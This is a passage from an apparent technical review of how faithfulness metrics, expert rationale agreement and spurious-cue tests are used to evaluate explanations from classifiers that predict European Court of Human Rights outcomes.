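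The raw numbers are hard to compare between models, because models differ in how much probability they give a label when they read nothing at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, proposed versions that adjust for this. They first reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better, and ignore any changes in the unexpected direction:

$$S(R) = 1 - \max(0,\ p(x) - p(R))$$

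$$C(R) = \max(0,\ p(x) - p(x \setminus R))$$

They then rescale both scores using a blank text, written $\varnothing$:

$$NS = \frac{S(R) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}, \qquad NC = \frac{C(R)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the rationale, 0.60 on the text without the rationale and 0.50 on blank text. Then $S(R)$ is 0.90, $S(\varnothing)$ is 0.60 and $C(R)$ is 0.30, so

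$$NS = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.75, \qquad NC = \frac{0.30}{1 - 0.60} = 0.75$$

The full text raises the probability by 0.40 compared with a blank page. The rationale alone produces three quarters of that rise, and removing it from the full text reduces the rise by the same fraction.

Both ideas are still used, though the details vary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures only whether the predicted label changes. With a yes-or-no label and a cut-off of 0.5, the rationale in the example would pass this version of the sufficiency test, because 0.80 is still a "yes", but fail the comprehensiveness test, because 0.60 is also a "yes".

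### High scores for the wrong paragraph

Suppose these four probabilities come from a classifier that predicts Article 3 for the invented prisoner who says that police officers beat him. The rationale is the paragraph in which a prison doctor renews his asthma prescription, and the classifier has learned to associate prison doctors with Article 3. Both normalised scores are 0.75, and they would also be 0.75 if the rationale were a description of the beating that had the same effect on the probabilities.

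A lawyer would choose the paragraph about his bruises. If the classifier makes little use of that paragraph, it might predict a probability of 0.60 from the paragraph alone and 0.88 from the text without it. The paragraph would then score only 0.25 for normalised sufficiency and 0.05 for normalised comprehensiveness.

The lawyer's paragraph should score lower, since this classifier hardly uses it. The scores measure faithfulness, and an explanation can be faithful even when the classifier's reason is bad. A high score for the asthma paragraph is useful if a lawyer has already noticed that the paragraph is irrelevant, but it can't replace the lawyer's judgment. Carton and colleagues similarly found, across a range of datasets and models, that human-marked rationales do not necessarily score well.

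Another weakness, as Carton and colleagues point out, is that a rationale full of irrelevant words can still do well on both scores. If the rationale is the whole text, $p(R)$ is 0.90 and the text without it is blank, so both normalised scores are a perfect 1. The scores therefore mean little unless something limits the length of the rationale, as the sparsity target does in the human rights model.

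Carton and colleagues suggest a more detailed check, which is to delete a growing share of the rationale's words at random and recalculate the scores each time. For film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, which suggests that many of the marked words were redundant. Sufficiency should also fall slowly for a rationale made up of repeated mentions of doctors, but quickly for one that depends on the start and end dates of a lawsuit. This check can't identify a surface cue either, because four paragraphs about four separate beatings would also be redundant.

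### When the model reads unfamiliar text

The scores are also flawed measures of faithfulness, because researchers calculate them by giving the model texts with large parts missing, which rarely resemble the documents it was trained on. The model's confidence may fall because important evidence is gone or simply because the input is unusual.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much this matters by building a wrapper around an ordinary classifier, with a second model trained to distinguish complete documents, explanations alone, and documents with the explanation removed. The wrapper returns the classifier's normal prediction for a complete document, total confidence in the predicted label for an explanation alone, and zero confidence in that label for a document without the explanation.

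On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the classifier's F1 on complete reviews, which stayed at 92.4. Randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best genuine explanation method reached 0.38 without it.

This is a deliberate trick, and ordinary classifiers contain no such detector. But it shows that the scores can change enormously while the model's behaviour on real documents stays the same.

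One proposed repair is to delete the selected text from all the training and test documents and train a new model on what remains. The new model is then tested on the same kind of incomplete documents it was trained on. But Hsia and colleagues object that this is no longer the model the researchers wanted to explain. In the prisoner's case, the new model might learn to use a different paragraph about a doctor. Accuracy would then hardly fall, even if the original model had depended heavily on the asthma paragraph.

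Another repair, EVAL-X, scores the selected text with a separate model trained on randomly masked documents. It was designed to catch selectors that encode the answer for the classifier, for example in punctuation marks. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

### The 2021 faithfulness results

Chalkidis and colleagues used the unnormalised scores, and calculated them for the articles that the applicant had really invoked instead of the ones the model predicted. They also measured micro-F1 when the model classified from its selected paragraphs alone and from the remaining paragraphs alone:

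| Training | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 from selected paragraphs | F1 from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity loss only | 0.063 | 0.181 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| With the original comprehensiveness loss | 0.069 | 0.171 | 68.1 | 59.0 |
| With the cosine comprehensiveness loss | 0.043 | 0.156 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
| With the singularity loss | 0.040 | 0.204 | 70.5 | 55.9 |
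| With silver supervision | 0.053 | 0.191 | 69.2 | 56.7 |

The model with the singularity loss did best in every column. Removing the roughly 70% of paragraphs it had not selected lowered the average probability by only 4 percentage points, while removing the roughly 30% it had selected lowered it by about 20. The selected paragraphs therefore matter more to its predictions than the others.

Some of its lead may come from training on an objective close to what the comprehensiveness score measures. The version of the singularity loss in the table rewards the model when its own selection gives better probabilities than a random one.

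Oddly, the two models trained with a comprehensiveness loss had the lowest comprehensiveness scores, probably because their training also includes $L_p^c$, the classification loss for the discarded paragraphs. A model trained to predict articles from those paragraphs will lose less confidence when given only them. The score therefore reflects this training as well as which paragraphs the model selected.

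Unfamiliar input is probably a smaller problem here than for a classifier trained on complete texts, because the human rights model is trained on partial selections throughout, and the singularity loss adds random ones. But even the model with the best scores on both measures found only a little over half of the paragraphs the expert chose, so its good scores show little about the quality of its legal reasons.

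### What the unselected paragraphs still reveal

If the selected paragraphs contained everything the model needed, the model would do no better than chance on the rest. The singularity model had a micro-F1 of 55.9 on the unselected paragraphs. A random classifier scored 30.8, and a program that named Article 6 in every test case would score about 29.

Its score on the entire input was 72.8, or 42.0 points above the random classifier. The unselected paragraphs kept 25.1 of those points:

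$$\frac{55.9 - 30.8}{72.8 - 30.8} \approx 0.60$$

The selected paragraphs kept about 95% by the same calculation. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so both groups of paragraphs must contain much of the same information.

Some of this overlap comes from the documents themselves, since topical words often recur across paragraphs. Real evidence also remains in the paragraphs that the expert marked and the model missed. A score of 55.9 therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on topical words.

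The rest of the overlap may come from the model's context layers, which pass information between paragraphs before the mask removes any of them. The selected paragraphs therefore carry information from the discarded ones, which probably makes the low sufficiency score of 0.040 look better than it should. The discarded paragraphs also carry information from the selected ones, which may make the comprehensiveness score of 0.204 look worse than it should.

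Researchers could measure the leak by deleting the selected paragraphs from the input before the context layers process it. If the micro-F1 stayed near 55.9, the remaining text would have to contain the information on its own. If it fell towards 30.8, most of the information would have to have leaked from the deleted paragraphs.

### The 2026 expert study

Namazov and colleagues compared faithfulness scores with expert judgments on a different task, predicting whether the Court found any violation. They built a new dataset because earlier ones had too few admissible cases. A legal expert helped them design filters based on each judgment's formal conclusions. The filters exclude cases that the Court declared inadmissible or struck out of its list, because the Court did not rule on whether there was a violation in those cases.

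Their classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. It can only read 512 tokens at a time, so they divided each case into chunks and added a layer to combine them. The F1 was 0.77 overall, 0.76 for Article 6 cases and 0.83 for Article 8 cases. Article 6 cases made up a third of the dataset but half of the errors, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the procedural complexity of Article 6.

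They then used two post-hoc methods to extract passages:

- MaRC searches for a mask over the text such that the classifier keeps its prediction when it reads the unmasked words, and loses it when it reads only the others.
- ISR tries several ways of scoring words for each case, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

The table compares them with three simpler methods. Attention uses the classifier's attention weights, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on texts similar to the one being explained. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 against the true labels when it is given only the extracted passages and when it is given only the remaining text.

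| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from passages | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of all the methods tested, as expected, since it searches for passages with nearly the same properties that the scores measure. ISR chooses passages by the effect of removing them, which fits its fairly high comprehensiveness and its near-random sufficiency.

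The random method scored 0.45 on comprehensiveness, meaning that removing randomly chosen text lowered the classifier's confidence nearly half as much as removing all of it. Part of every comprehensiveness score may therefore come from the disruption of removing text, regardless of which text is removed.

The F1 results rank the methods differently from the faithfulness scores. Attention had almost the same faithfulness scores as random selection, yet its passages gave an F1 of 0.73, close to the 0.77 from the full text. Removing LIME's passages lowered F1 the most, to 0.41. F1 depends only on whether the predicted label is correct. If the classifier's confidence in a correct "violation" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the sufficiency score gets much worse but F1 doesn't change. The choice of score can therefore determine which method looks best.

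### What the experts thought

For each of the ten cases in the expert evaluation, the second expert judged three sets of passages, one each from the first expert, MaRC and ISR. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines for this on twelve pilot decisions.

The second expert's answers on support and on sufficiency agreed for all 30 sets:

| Source of the passages | Supportive and sufficient | Neither |
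|---|---|---|
| First expert | 8 | 2 |
| MaRC | 3 | 7 |
| ISR | 1 | 9 |

In the two cases where the first expert's passages failed, both about Article 8, the passages from MaRC and ISR failed too. The facts of those cases may not be enough to show a violation. In the other eight cases, MaRC failed five times and ISR seven. With so few cases, the gap between the two methods could easily be chance, but the expert's passages did at least as well as either method's in every case.

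Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts "despite strong faithfulness scores". That description fits MaRC better than ISR, whose sufficiency was barely above the random method's. MaRC's results are enough to support the conclusion, since it had the best scores on both measures and the expert still rejected seven of its ten sets.

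The comparison was not fully blind. In the printed examples, the machine's passages are in lower case, with odd spacing and placeholders for unrecognised characters, while the human passages look like normal text. The expert could probably tell them apart and may have judged the machine's passages more strictly as a result.

The more important limit is that many of the rejected passages were broken fragments. ISR extracted pieces such as "gift . b . annulment" from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a disputed flat. A lawyer would reject these whether the classifier had relied on topical words, the right facts or something else. The study shows that high faithfulness scores can accompany poor legal reasons, but it does not show that topical cues caused the poor reasons.

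The guidelines let experts rate each passage as "relevant but unsupportive", which describes the topical error that Chalkidis and colleagues reported, or as "incomplete" if it made no sense. Counting these two ratings would have shown how many failures were topical and how many were garbled passages. Namazov and colleagues left the passage-level ratings out of their analysis because they did not find them informative enough.

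Readable passages would not have been conclusive either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial signals in training data and confirmed that their models relied on them. The three types of post-hoc explanation they tested were ineffective at revealing signals the user did not already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also made models appear to rely on a spurious signal when they did not. A lawyer who sees many medical passages in a post-hoc explanation therefore can't be sure that the classifier uses them.

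### Language models as judges

Expert judgments on the ten cases cost Namazov and colleagues thousands of euros, so they tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They gave the same 30 sets of passages to Llama-3.1, Mistral and SaulLM, three small models with seven or eight billion parameters each. SaulLM was trained on legal text. They ran each model at three levels of randomness and took the majority answer.

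The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sets on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each accepts a set. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Llama did best on sufficiency. It agreed with the expert on 21 of the 30 sets, or 70%, which sounds respectable. But it called 27 of the sets insufficient, and the expert called 18 insufficient, so chance alone would produce 58% agreement:

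$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.57. On whether the passages supported a violation, SaulLM had the highest kappa, 0.23, and Mistral's was exactly 0.00. Giving the models the expert's answers for the other four cases on the same article did not improve the best result on either question. The models also mostly agreed poorly with each other.

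A simple program that accepted everything the first expert had marked and rejected everything from MaRC and ISR would have done better. It would have agreed with the second expert on 24 of the 30 sets, for a kappa of about 0.57, and it could have told the expert's passages from the machines' by checking for capital letters. Future tests of language models as judges should therefore put all the passages in the same format, and include more good passages from machines and more bad ones from humans.

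The models' written explanations show one way they went wrong. The expert dismissed ISR's fragments from *Malayevy* as "random words". Mistral accepted the same fragments as support for a violation of Article 8, and explained that the applicants had not received adequate reasons for their eviction. The fragments mention an eviction but nothing about the reasons for it.

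## How reliable is a lawyer's selection as the yardstick?

Two specialists in human rights law who marked the same 40 cases agreed only weakly about which words mattered. A gold rationale from a single lawyer, like the one Chalkidis and colleagues used, is therefore an uncertain standard. But the classifiers tested on those cases agreed with each specialist even less than the specialists agreed with each other, so disagreement among lawyers can explain only part of the mismatch.

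### The RaVE study

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) introduced the dataset RaVE (Rationale Variation in ECHR). They sampled 50 judgments from 2019 to 2022, used ten to develop the instructions and kept 40 for the study. The sample covers ten articles of the Convention. Applicants invoked each article in at least five cases, including at least two where the Court found a violation and two where it did not.

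Both experts co-authored the study. One had worked at the Court as a case lawyer, and the other was a visiting law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee.

The experts read the facts and marked the relevant words separately for each article at issue. A case with complaints under Articles 3 and 5 therefore has two sets of marks from each expert, and the 40 cases produced 76 case-and-article pairs. The experts also predicted whether the Court had found a violation and recorded how familiar they were with the case.

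The instructions were to select facts that made a finding of a violation more likely or less likely. This is broader than the 2021 task, since a RaVE rationale also includes facts that help the government.

### What a kappa of 0.24 means

The average agreement between the experts, corrected for chance, was a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. For single pairs it ranged from -0.03 to 0.56.

Suppose the facts of a case run to 1,000 words and each expert marks 200 of them, with 80 words in common. Both experts leave 680 words unmarked, so they agree on 760 words out of 1,000, or 76%. That sounds high, but two people who each marked 200 words at random would agree on 68%, mostly because they would both leave so much unmarked. The kappa is

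$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

With marks of this length, two experts share $40 + 160\kappa$ words. The experts' average $\kappa$ of 0.24 would mean they shared about 78 of their 200 words, compared with 40 by chance. The best pair would share about 130, and the worst about 35.

Kappa can also be low when people hardly disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three law students judged whether GPT-5.4's assessments contained each of four standard legal steps. They disagreed about only 11 of 240 steps, but kappa was 0.14 because the steps were nearly always present, which made chance agreement very high. RaVE's low average probably reflects real disagreement, since in the example above, where kappa is 0.25, the experts each reject most of what the other marked.

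For comparison, *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 among three people who marked the words that made online posts hateful. Alpha is related to kappa and also corrects for chance agreement. Court cases are much longer than posts, and a lawyer can often prove the same point from several passages. If one expert marks a judge's reasons for detention where they first appear and the other marks the same reasons three paragraphs later, a word-level kappa counts this as disagreement. To limit this problem, the RaVE experts were instructed to mark only one mention of a repeated fact, usually the first, unless the repetition itself mattered.

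### Why the experts disagreed

Xu and colleagues considered four main sources of disagreement:

- The law may be unclear, so that more than one reading of a rule is reasonable.
- The facts may be hard to follow, for example because they are repetitive or too detailed.
- The experts may know too little about the allegation, such as which part of an article the applicant relied on.
- The experts may differ in personal judgement.

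They also listed careless marking, problems with the annotation software, and changes over time in an expert's habits or the case law, but had no measure for these.

To test the four main sources, they chose measurable features and compared the average kappa of pairs with and without each feature. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no real effect.

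| Feature | Suspected source | Kappa with it | Kappa without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database omitted the allegation | Missing detail | 0.086 | 0.278 | 0.000008 |
| The article was Article 6 | Missing detail | 0.150 | 0.260 | 0.020 |
| The judges split their vote | Unclear law | 0.344 | 0.218 | 0.002 |
| The Court listed it as a key case | Unclear law | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.856 |

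The experts' agreement differed most by whether HUDOC, the Court's public database, listed the allegation. HUDOC often leaves out an applicant's secondary allegations. The researchers recovered these by reading the judgments, and found that its list seemed wrong or incomplete for about a quarter of the 50 cases. Where HUDOC had omitted the allegation, the experts agreed little more often than they would have by chance. The Court's staff may include few facts that bear specifically on a secondary allegation, which would leave each expert to guess what the applicant had in mind.

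Article 6 causes a similar difficulty because it contains many separate guarantees. An expert who thinks the complaint is about delay will mark dates, while one who thinks it is about a biased judge will mark what the judge did. The guarantees are easy to confuse. For example, the 2021 caption for *Brajović* treats a complaint about access to a court as one about delay.

Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was -0.269 ($p = 0.019$), so the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 7% of the variation in agreement (the correlation squared).

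Experts agreed more on cases where the judges' votes were split. The researchers had expected the reverse, because if judges disagree when the law is unclear, experts should disagree too. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled between the judgment and the annotation. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* uses judges' votes more directly, by checking whether a model is less confident when the judges were divided. It found only limited alignment between the models' confidence and the votes.

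These results are less certain than the p-values suggest. A t-test treats the 76 pairs as independent, but they come from only 40 cases, and all pairs from the same case share the same judges' vote and number of paragraphs. The researchers also tested seven features, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The results for Article 6 and for the number of paragraphs do not meet that threshold. The result for omitted allegations is by far the strongest.

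### A confusing result about predictions

The two measures of the experts' personal judgement were their predictions and the difference in how familiar they were with the case. The difference in familiarity had no clear effect on agreement.

The study also compared pairs of experts who predicted the same outcome with pairs who predicted different outcomes. The average kappa for the text they marked was 0.341 in one group and 0.225 in the other ($p = 0.038$), but the study is inconsistent about which group is which. According to the discussion, experts agreed more about the text when they predicted different outcomes, which it describes as surprising. The variable's name, "Difference in Outcome Prediction", fits that reading. But in the description of the coding, a 1 means that both experts made the same prediction, and 0.341 is the average for pairs coded 1. On that reading, experts who predicted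 the same outcome marked more of the same text, which is unsurprising.

The released data do not settle the matter. Their public page, mistakenly titled *Dataset Card for VECHR*, lists columns for the article, the outcome, both sets of marks and the facts, but none labelled as the experts' predictions.

The averages themselves provide a clue. If $w$ is the share of pairs coded 1, then the overall average must satisfy

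$$0.341w + 0.225(1 - w) \approx 0.24$$

This gives a $w$ of about 0.13. Allowing for rounding, between 7 and 13 of the 76 pairs had a 1. If a 1 meant the same prediction, two specialists would have given opposite answers to a yes-or-no question more than 80% of the time, much more often than by chance. More likely, a 1 meant different predictions and the description of the coding is a mistake.

The researchers therefore probably found the surprising version, although the finding rests on roughly a dozen pairs. It also makes legal sense, because two lawyers can agree that a case depends on how long a prisoner waited for a doctor and disagree about whether the wait was too long.

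### How closely the models agreed with each expert

Xu and colleagues then compared the experts' marks with the words that classifiers relied on. The classifiers predicted violations from the allegations as well as the facts, a setup that Santosh and colleagues had introduced a year earlier.

The researchers used integrated gradients to extract rationales, because none of these models selects its own. This post-hoc method gradually changes the input from a blank text to the real one and adds up how much each word affects the output along the way. Words that scored above a threshold counted as the model's selection.

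Half of the models are given only the facts and the list of allegations, and the others are also given the text of the article. Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*, had developed this design because a lawyer decides a case by applying a rule to the facts, but an ordinary classifier is never given the rule. They worried that such a classifier would learn from distractors that happen to correlate with an outcome.

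Their model first turns each sentence of the facts and each sentence of the article into a vector. It then scores how well fact sentence $i$ matches article sentence $j$ by multiplying their vectors:

$$e_{ij} = h_i \cdot s_j$$

The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the article's sentences into a new vector for the fact. Suppose a fact about five days in a cell without a court hearing scores 2 against Article 5's sentence on prompt review and 0 against another sentence. The weights are $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12, so the mixture comes mostly from the first sentence. Later layers combine this mixture with the original fact and output yes or no for that one article.

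Because the article is part of the input, the model can also be used on articles that were absent from its training. Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair trained it on five articles and tested it on five others. They found this difficult, but the model did better when the new articles were related to the ones it was trained on.

RaVE includes three models of each type, which differ in the version of BERT they use:

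| Input | Kappa with first expert | Kappa with second expert | Micro-F1 | F1 on contested allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and allegations | 0.114–0.116 | 0.092–0.094 | 65.5–66.0 | 58.0–58.4 |
| The same, plus the article's text | 0.115–0.118 | 0.093–0.098 | 74.4–74.6 | 61.2–61.4 |

The last column compares only cases in which the applicant invoked the article, so a model gets no credit for rejecting articles that nobody invoked. The article's text increased micro-F1 by almost nine points but this stricter score by only about three.

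It made almost no difference to agreement with the experts. The kappas rose by less than 0.01, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. One possible reason is that the articles are short and general. Article 3 prohibits "inhuman or degrading treatment" without specifying how small a cell or how long a wait for a doctor is degrading. Lawyers learn that from earlier judgments, which these models did not read.

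All the models agreed slightly more with the first expert, perhaps because that expert tended to mark longer passages.

### Have newer models done better?

These results are for 2023 models built on BERT. *VECHR* (Xu, Staufer and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of comparison on a related task, predicting why the Court regarded an applicant as vulnerable, for example because of age or detention. The cases all involved Article 3. The models' kappas with the experts' marks were between 0.02 and 0.11, and only one expert marked each case.

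The closest recent evidence concerns GPT-5.4, but researchers compared the paragraphs it cited with the Court's citations, not with experts' marks, so it is unclear whether it would agree with RaVE's experts more than the older models did. GPT-5.4 also wrote out its reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the law students scored how completely its steps covered the Court's own, and the averages ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. Here too, good predictions were not a sign of good reasons, since the scores were almost the same whether GPT-5.4 had predicted the outcome correctly (4.27) or not (4.20).

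### Why these kappas do not compare with the 2021 scores

The best model in the 2021 study covered about 28% of the distance between random selection and full agreement with the expert. When both sides select the same number of items, this share equals kappa, so the model's score resembles a kappa of 0.28. That is higher than the kappa of 0.24 between RaVE's two experts, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model had reached the level of a human lawyer.

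However, experts can agree on paragraphs more easily than on words. Suppose a case has ten paragraphs of 100 words each. One expert marks the first half of paragraph 3, and the other marks the second half. The kappa is 1 if researchers count paragraphs, but about -0.05 if they count words, because the experts marked no words in common. Xu, Staufer and colleagues chose word-level marks because they thought scores for whole paragraphs made models' explanations look better than they were.

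The tasks also differ, because the 2021 marks cover only signs of a complaint and are not separated by article. A fair comparison would need a second lawyer to mark the 50 cases from 2021 under the original instructions.

Word-level kappas can also understate how well a model's highlights match an expert's. Experts tend to mark long stretches of text, while integrated gradients may highlight a few scattered words. In the example of 1,000 words, a model that highlighted only 15 words, all of them among an expert's 200, would have a kappa of about 0.11. The RaVE models scored at that level, so their low kappas could partly reflect the number of words highlighted.

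### How far disagreement excuses a model

If two specialists share fewer than half of their marked words, some of a model's apparent errors are choices that another specialist would have made. A researcher with only one expert's marks can't tell which ones. This problem applies to the 2021 gold rationales, and especially to small differences between methods, such as the 1.7 points that the singularity loss added.

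Disagreement also lowers the score that researchers can reasonably expect from a model. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates such a limit for other language tasks by measuring how well one person's answers match everyone's combined answers. If a second expert reaches only 0.24 against the first, demanding 0.80 from a model would be unreasonable.

But a model's kappa with each expert can be higher than the 0.24 between the experts. In the example, a model that marked only the 80 words both experts marked, the core of the case on which they agree, would have a kappa of about 0.52 with each of them. The RaVE models' averages were at least three standard errors below even the experts' 0.24.

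The models probably highlighted some words that both experts considered irrelevant. If a model marked 200 words and had kappas of 0.118 and 0.098, it would share about 59 words with one expert and 56 with the other. That would leave at least 85 words that neither expert marked, and more if the two groups overlapped. The true figure depends on how many words the models highlighted, but disagreement between the experts can't justify highlighting words that neither of them marked.

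The same reasoning applies to the topical paragraphs of 2021. Lawyers might reasonably disagree about paragraph 10 in *Kaimova*, since it helps to prove that the authorities knew about the prisoner's tuberculosis, but they are unlikely to disagree about an asthma prescription in a case about a police beating. A second expert would be most useful for separating these two kinds of error, which count equally when only one expert marks the paragraphs.

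### A better yardstick

With marks from several experts, researchers could score a paragraph by how many of them chose it. Selecting a paragraph is defensible if two out of five lawyers marked it, and much more clearly a mistake if none did.

The experts should mark each article separately, as in RaVE, and know exactly what the applicant alleged. "Article 6, length of proceedings" leaves less to guess than "Article 6". Practice with shared instructions may help. When Xu, Staufer and colleagues had three people label types of vulnerability, their kappa rose from 0.39 in the first pilot round to 0.64 in the second, although this measured agreement on labels, not passages. The form of the task may also matter, since the lawyers who tested the guidelines of Namazov and colleagues agreed more closely when they judged ready-made passages, with alphas of 0.73 and 0.53.

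High agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share the same bias. Three language models that rated GPT-5.4's reasoning agreed with one another more than the law students did. On how complete the steps were, alpha was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students. But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33.

Experts should also explain their choices in their own words. RaVE's researchers acknowledge that two lawyers may mark the same sentence for different reasons, and that the marks do not show how a fact supports a conclusion. *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, shows what an explanation can add. GPT-5.4 suggested that the restriction was unlawful, and gave weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that it was. The study's written analysis points out that Türkiye's Constitutional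 Court had overturned that ruling. It adds that the European Court accepted the restriction as lawful partly because neither side disputed this, which GPT-5.4 could not have known from its input. Highlighting the paragraph about the lower court would not have revealed the model's mistake or the information missing from its input.

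## How can one test whether a model relies on a particular cue?

A lawyer's rejection of a paragraph that a model selected raises a suspicion about the model's reasons but cannot confirm it. In *Kaimova v. Russia*, the model may have selected paragraph 10 because of the word "tuberculosis", because of information from other paragraphs, or through an accident of training, and the expert's marks would be the same in each case. To find out which, researchers have to change the text the model receives or the data it learns from and measure the effect on its output.

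There are four main ways to look for a cue, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. List the words that best predict the label. This shows which cues the data contain, but the model may not use them.
2. Insert a suspected cue into a text, or delete it. If the prediction changes, the model probably responds to the cue, though it may also be reacting to an odd-looking text.
3. Remove the cue from the training data and train a new model. This shows whether a model can do as well without it.
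4. Vary one fact and keep the rest of the case the same, after a lawyer has decided whether the change matters. This can separate a response to the topic from a response to the legal wrong.

### Finding suspicious words

Santosh and colleagues looked for cues with decision trees, simple models that classify a text through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains the word "lawyer". They limited each tree to at most three questions per text. They trained a tree, noted the words it used, deleted those words from the data and trained another, so each round revealed a new set of strong predictors.

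A word that occurs in only a few cases can seem highly predictive by chance. To drop such words, the researchers calculated the local mutual information of each word $t$ and label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(t,y) = p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more common the word is with that label than overall, and $p(t,y)$ gives more weight to frequent words. In a dataset with 3,549 non-violation cases and about as many violation cases, a rare word that occurs in three non-violation cases and nowhere else has a logarithm of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A word that occurs in 68% of non-violation cases and 17% of violation cases has a logarithm of only $\ln(0.68/0.425)$, or 0.47. Multiplying each logarithm by the number of non-violation cases that contain the word reverses the order, giving about 2 for the rare word and about 1,130 for the common one.

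A legal expert then sorted the remaining words into legally relevant and spurious ones, which takes much less work than marking whole cases. These are some of the words she called spurious:

| Task | Spurious words |
|---|---|
| Whether the Court found any violation | represented, national, summarised, lawyer |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | born, adjourned, detained, investigation |
| Which articles the Court found violated | stated, could, arrested, within |
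| The same, with the allegations given | february, religious, letter, damage |

The expert counted a word as relevant if it could be used by itself in legal reasoning. She decided that "religious" could not, because it does not describe what a rule requires. Under Article 9, which protects freedom of religion, the Court considers criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. Restrictions on religion also come up under other articles.

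Her decision is easier to defend because "religious" comes from the task in which the model is already given the list of alleged articles. The model does not need the word to recognise an Article 9 complaint, and the word can't show whether a restriction was justified. In allegation prediction, the same word would be a sensible reason to predict Article 9.

But the expert's criterion is very strict, because hardly any single word could show that a state broke the law. Describing the facts that support a complaint may also require the word "religious", for instance if the police closed a religious community's only place of worship. A model that learned to ignore the word might miss part of what happened.

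The list for allegation prediction includes "detained", which is harder to accept as spurious. Article 5 protects liberty, and people who were never detained rarely have a complaint under it. "Investigation" is also a doubtful entry, since Articles 2 and 3 can require states to investigate suspicious deaths and credible claims of ill-treatment. The lists therefore mix words that reflect how judgments happen to be drafted with words that are relevant to real complaints. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might divide the words differently.

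The method also works less well when the cue is a topic. In allegation prediction, the trees stayed nearly as accurate after several rounds of deletions, because other topical words replaced the deleted ones. Decision trees can find a single giveaway, but a health cue could be spread over "doctor", "diagnosis", "hospital" and dozens of other words.

### The word "represented"

The clearest cue in the 2019 dataset for predicting whether the Court found any violation was the word "represented". It appears in 68% of the non-violation cases and 17% of the violation cases, the figures used in the calculation above. Santosh and colleagues link the word to violations in one sentence, but their table and later experiment both indicate that it is associated with non-violations.

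Most of the cases labelled as non-violations were inadmissible applications, and the facts of almost all of those open with a formulaic sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The mention of a lawyer therefore indicates what kind of document the facts came from, not that having a lawyer made these applicants lose.

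Suppose a program answered "non-violation" whenever it found "represented" and "violation" whenever it did not. Its accuracy on the training cases would be

$$\frac{0.68 \times 3549 + 0.83 \times 3551}{7100} \approx 0.755$$

Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, would also be about 75. The researchers' BERT-based model scored 81.23 on the test cases. The comparison is loose because inadmissible applications make up a smaller share of the non-violations in the test set. Still, one word could clearly account for much of a good score.

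To check whether neural models used the word, Santosh and colleagues inserted it into facts from a case where the Court had found a violation, and the models' prediction flipped. They do not report how often this happened or whether inserting another word would have had the same effect. Still, the experiment provides evidence that the frequencies could not provide, because the inserted word was the only change to the case.

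### Paragraph numbers

One could also tell the type of document from the paragraph numbers. In admissible cases the section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts start at a higher number. The first paragraph number averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases.

When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the macro-F1 of a model trained with them fell from 81.23 to 51.16, little better than guessing. Some of the fall may have a different cause. A few inadmissible cases are so short that they contain no paragraph numbers, so the model may have associated missing numbers with inadmissibility and predicted "non-violation" far too often.

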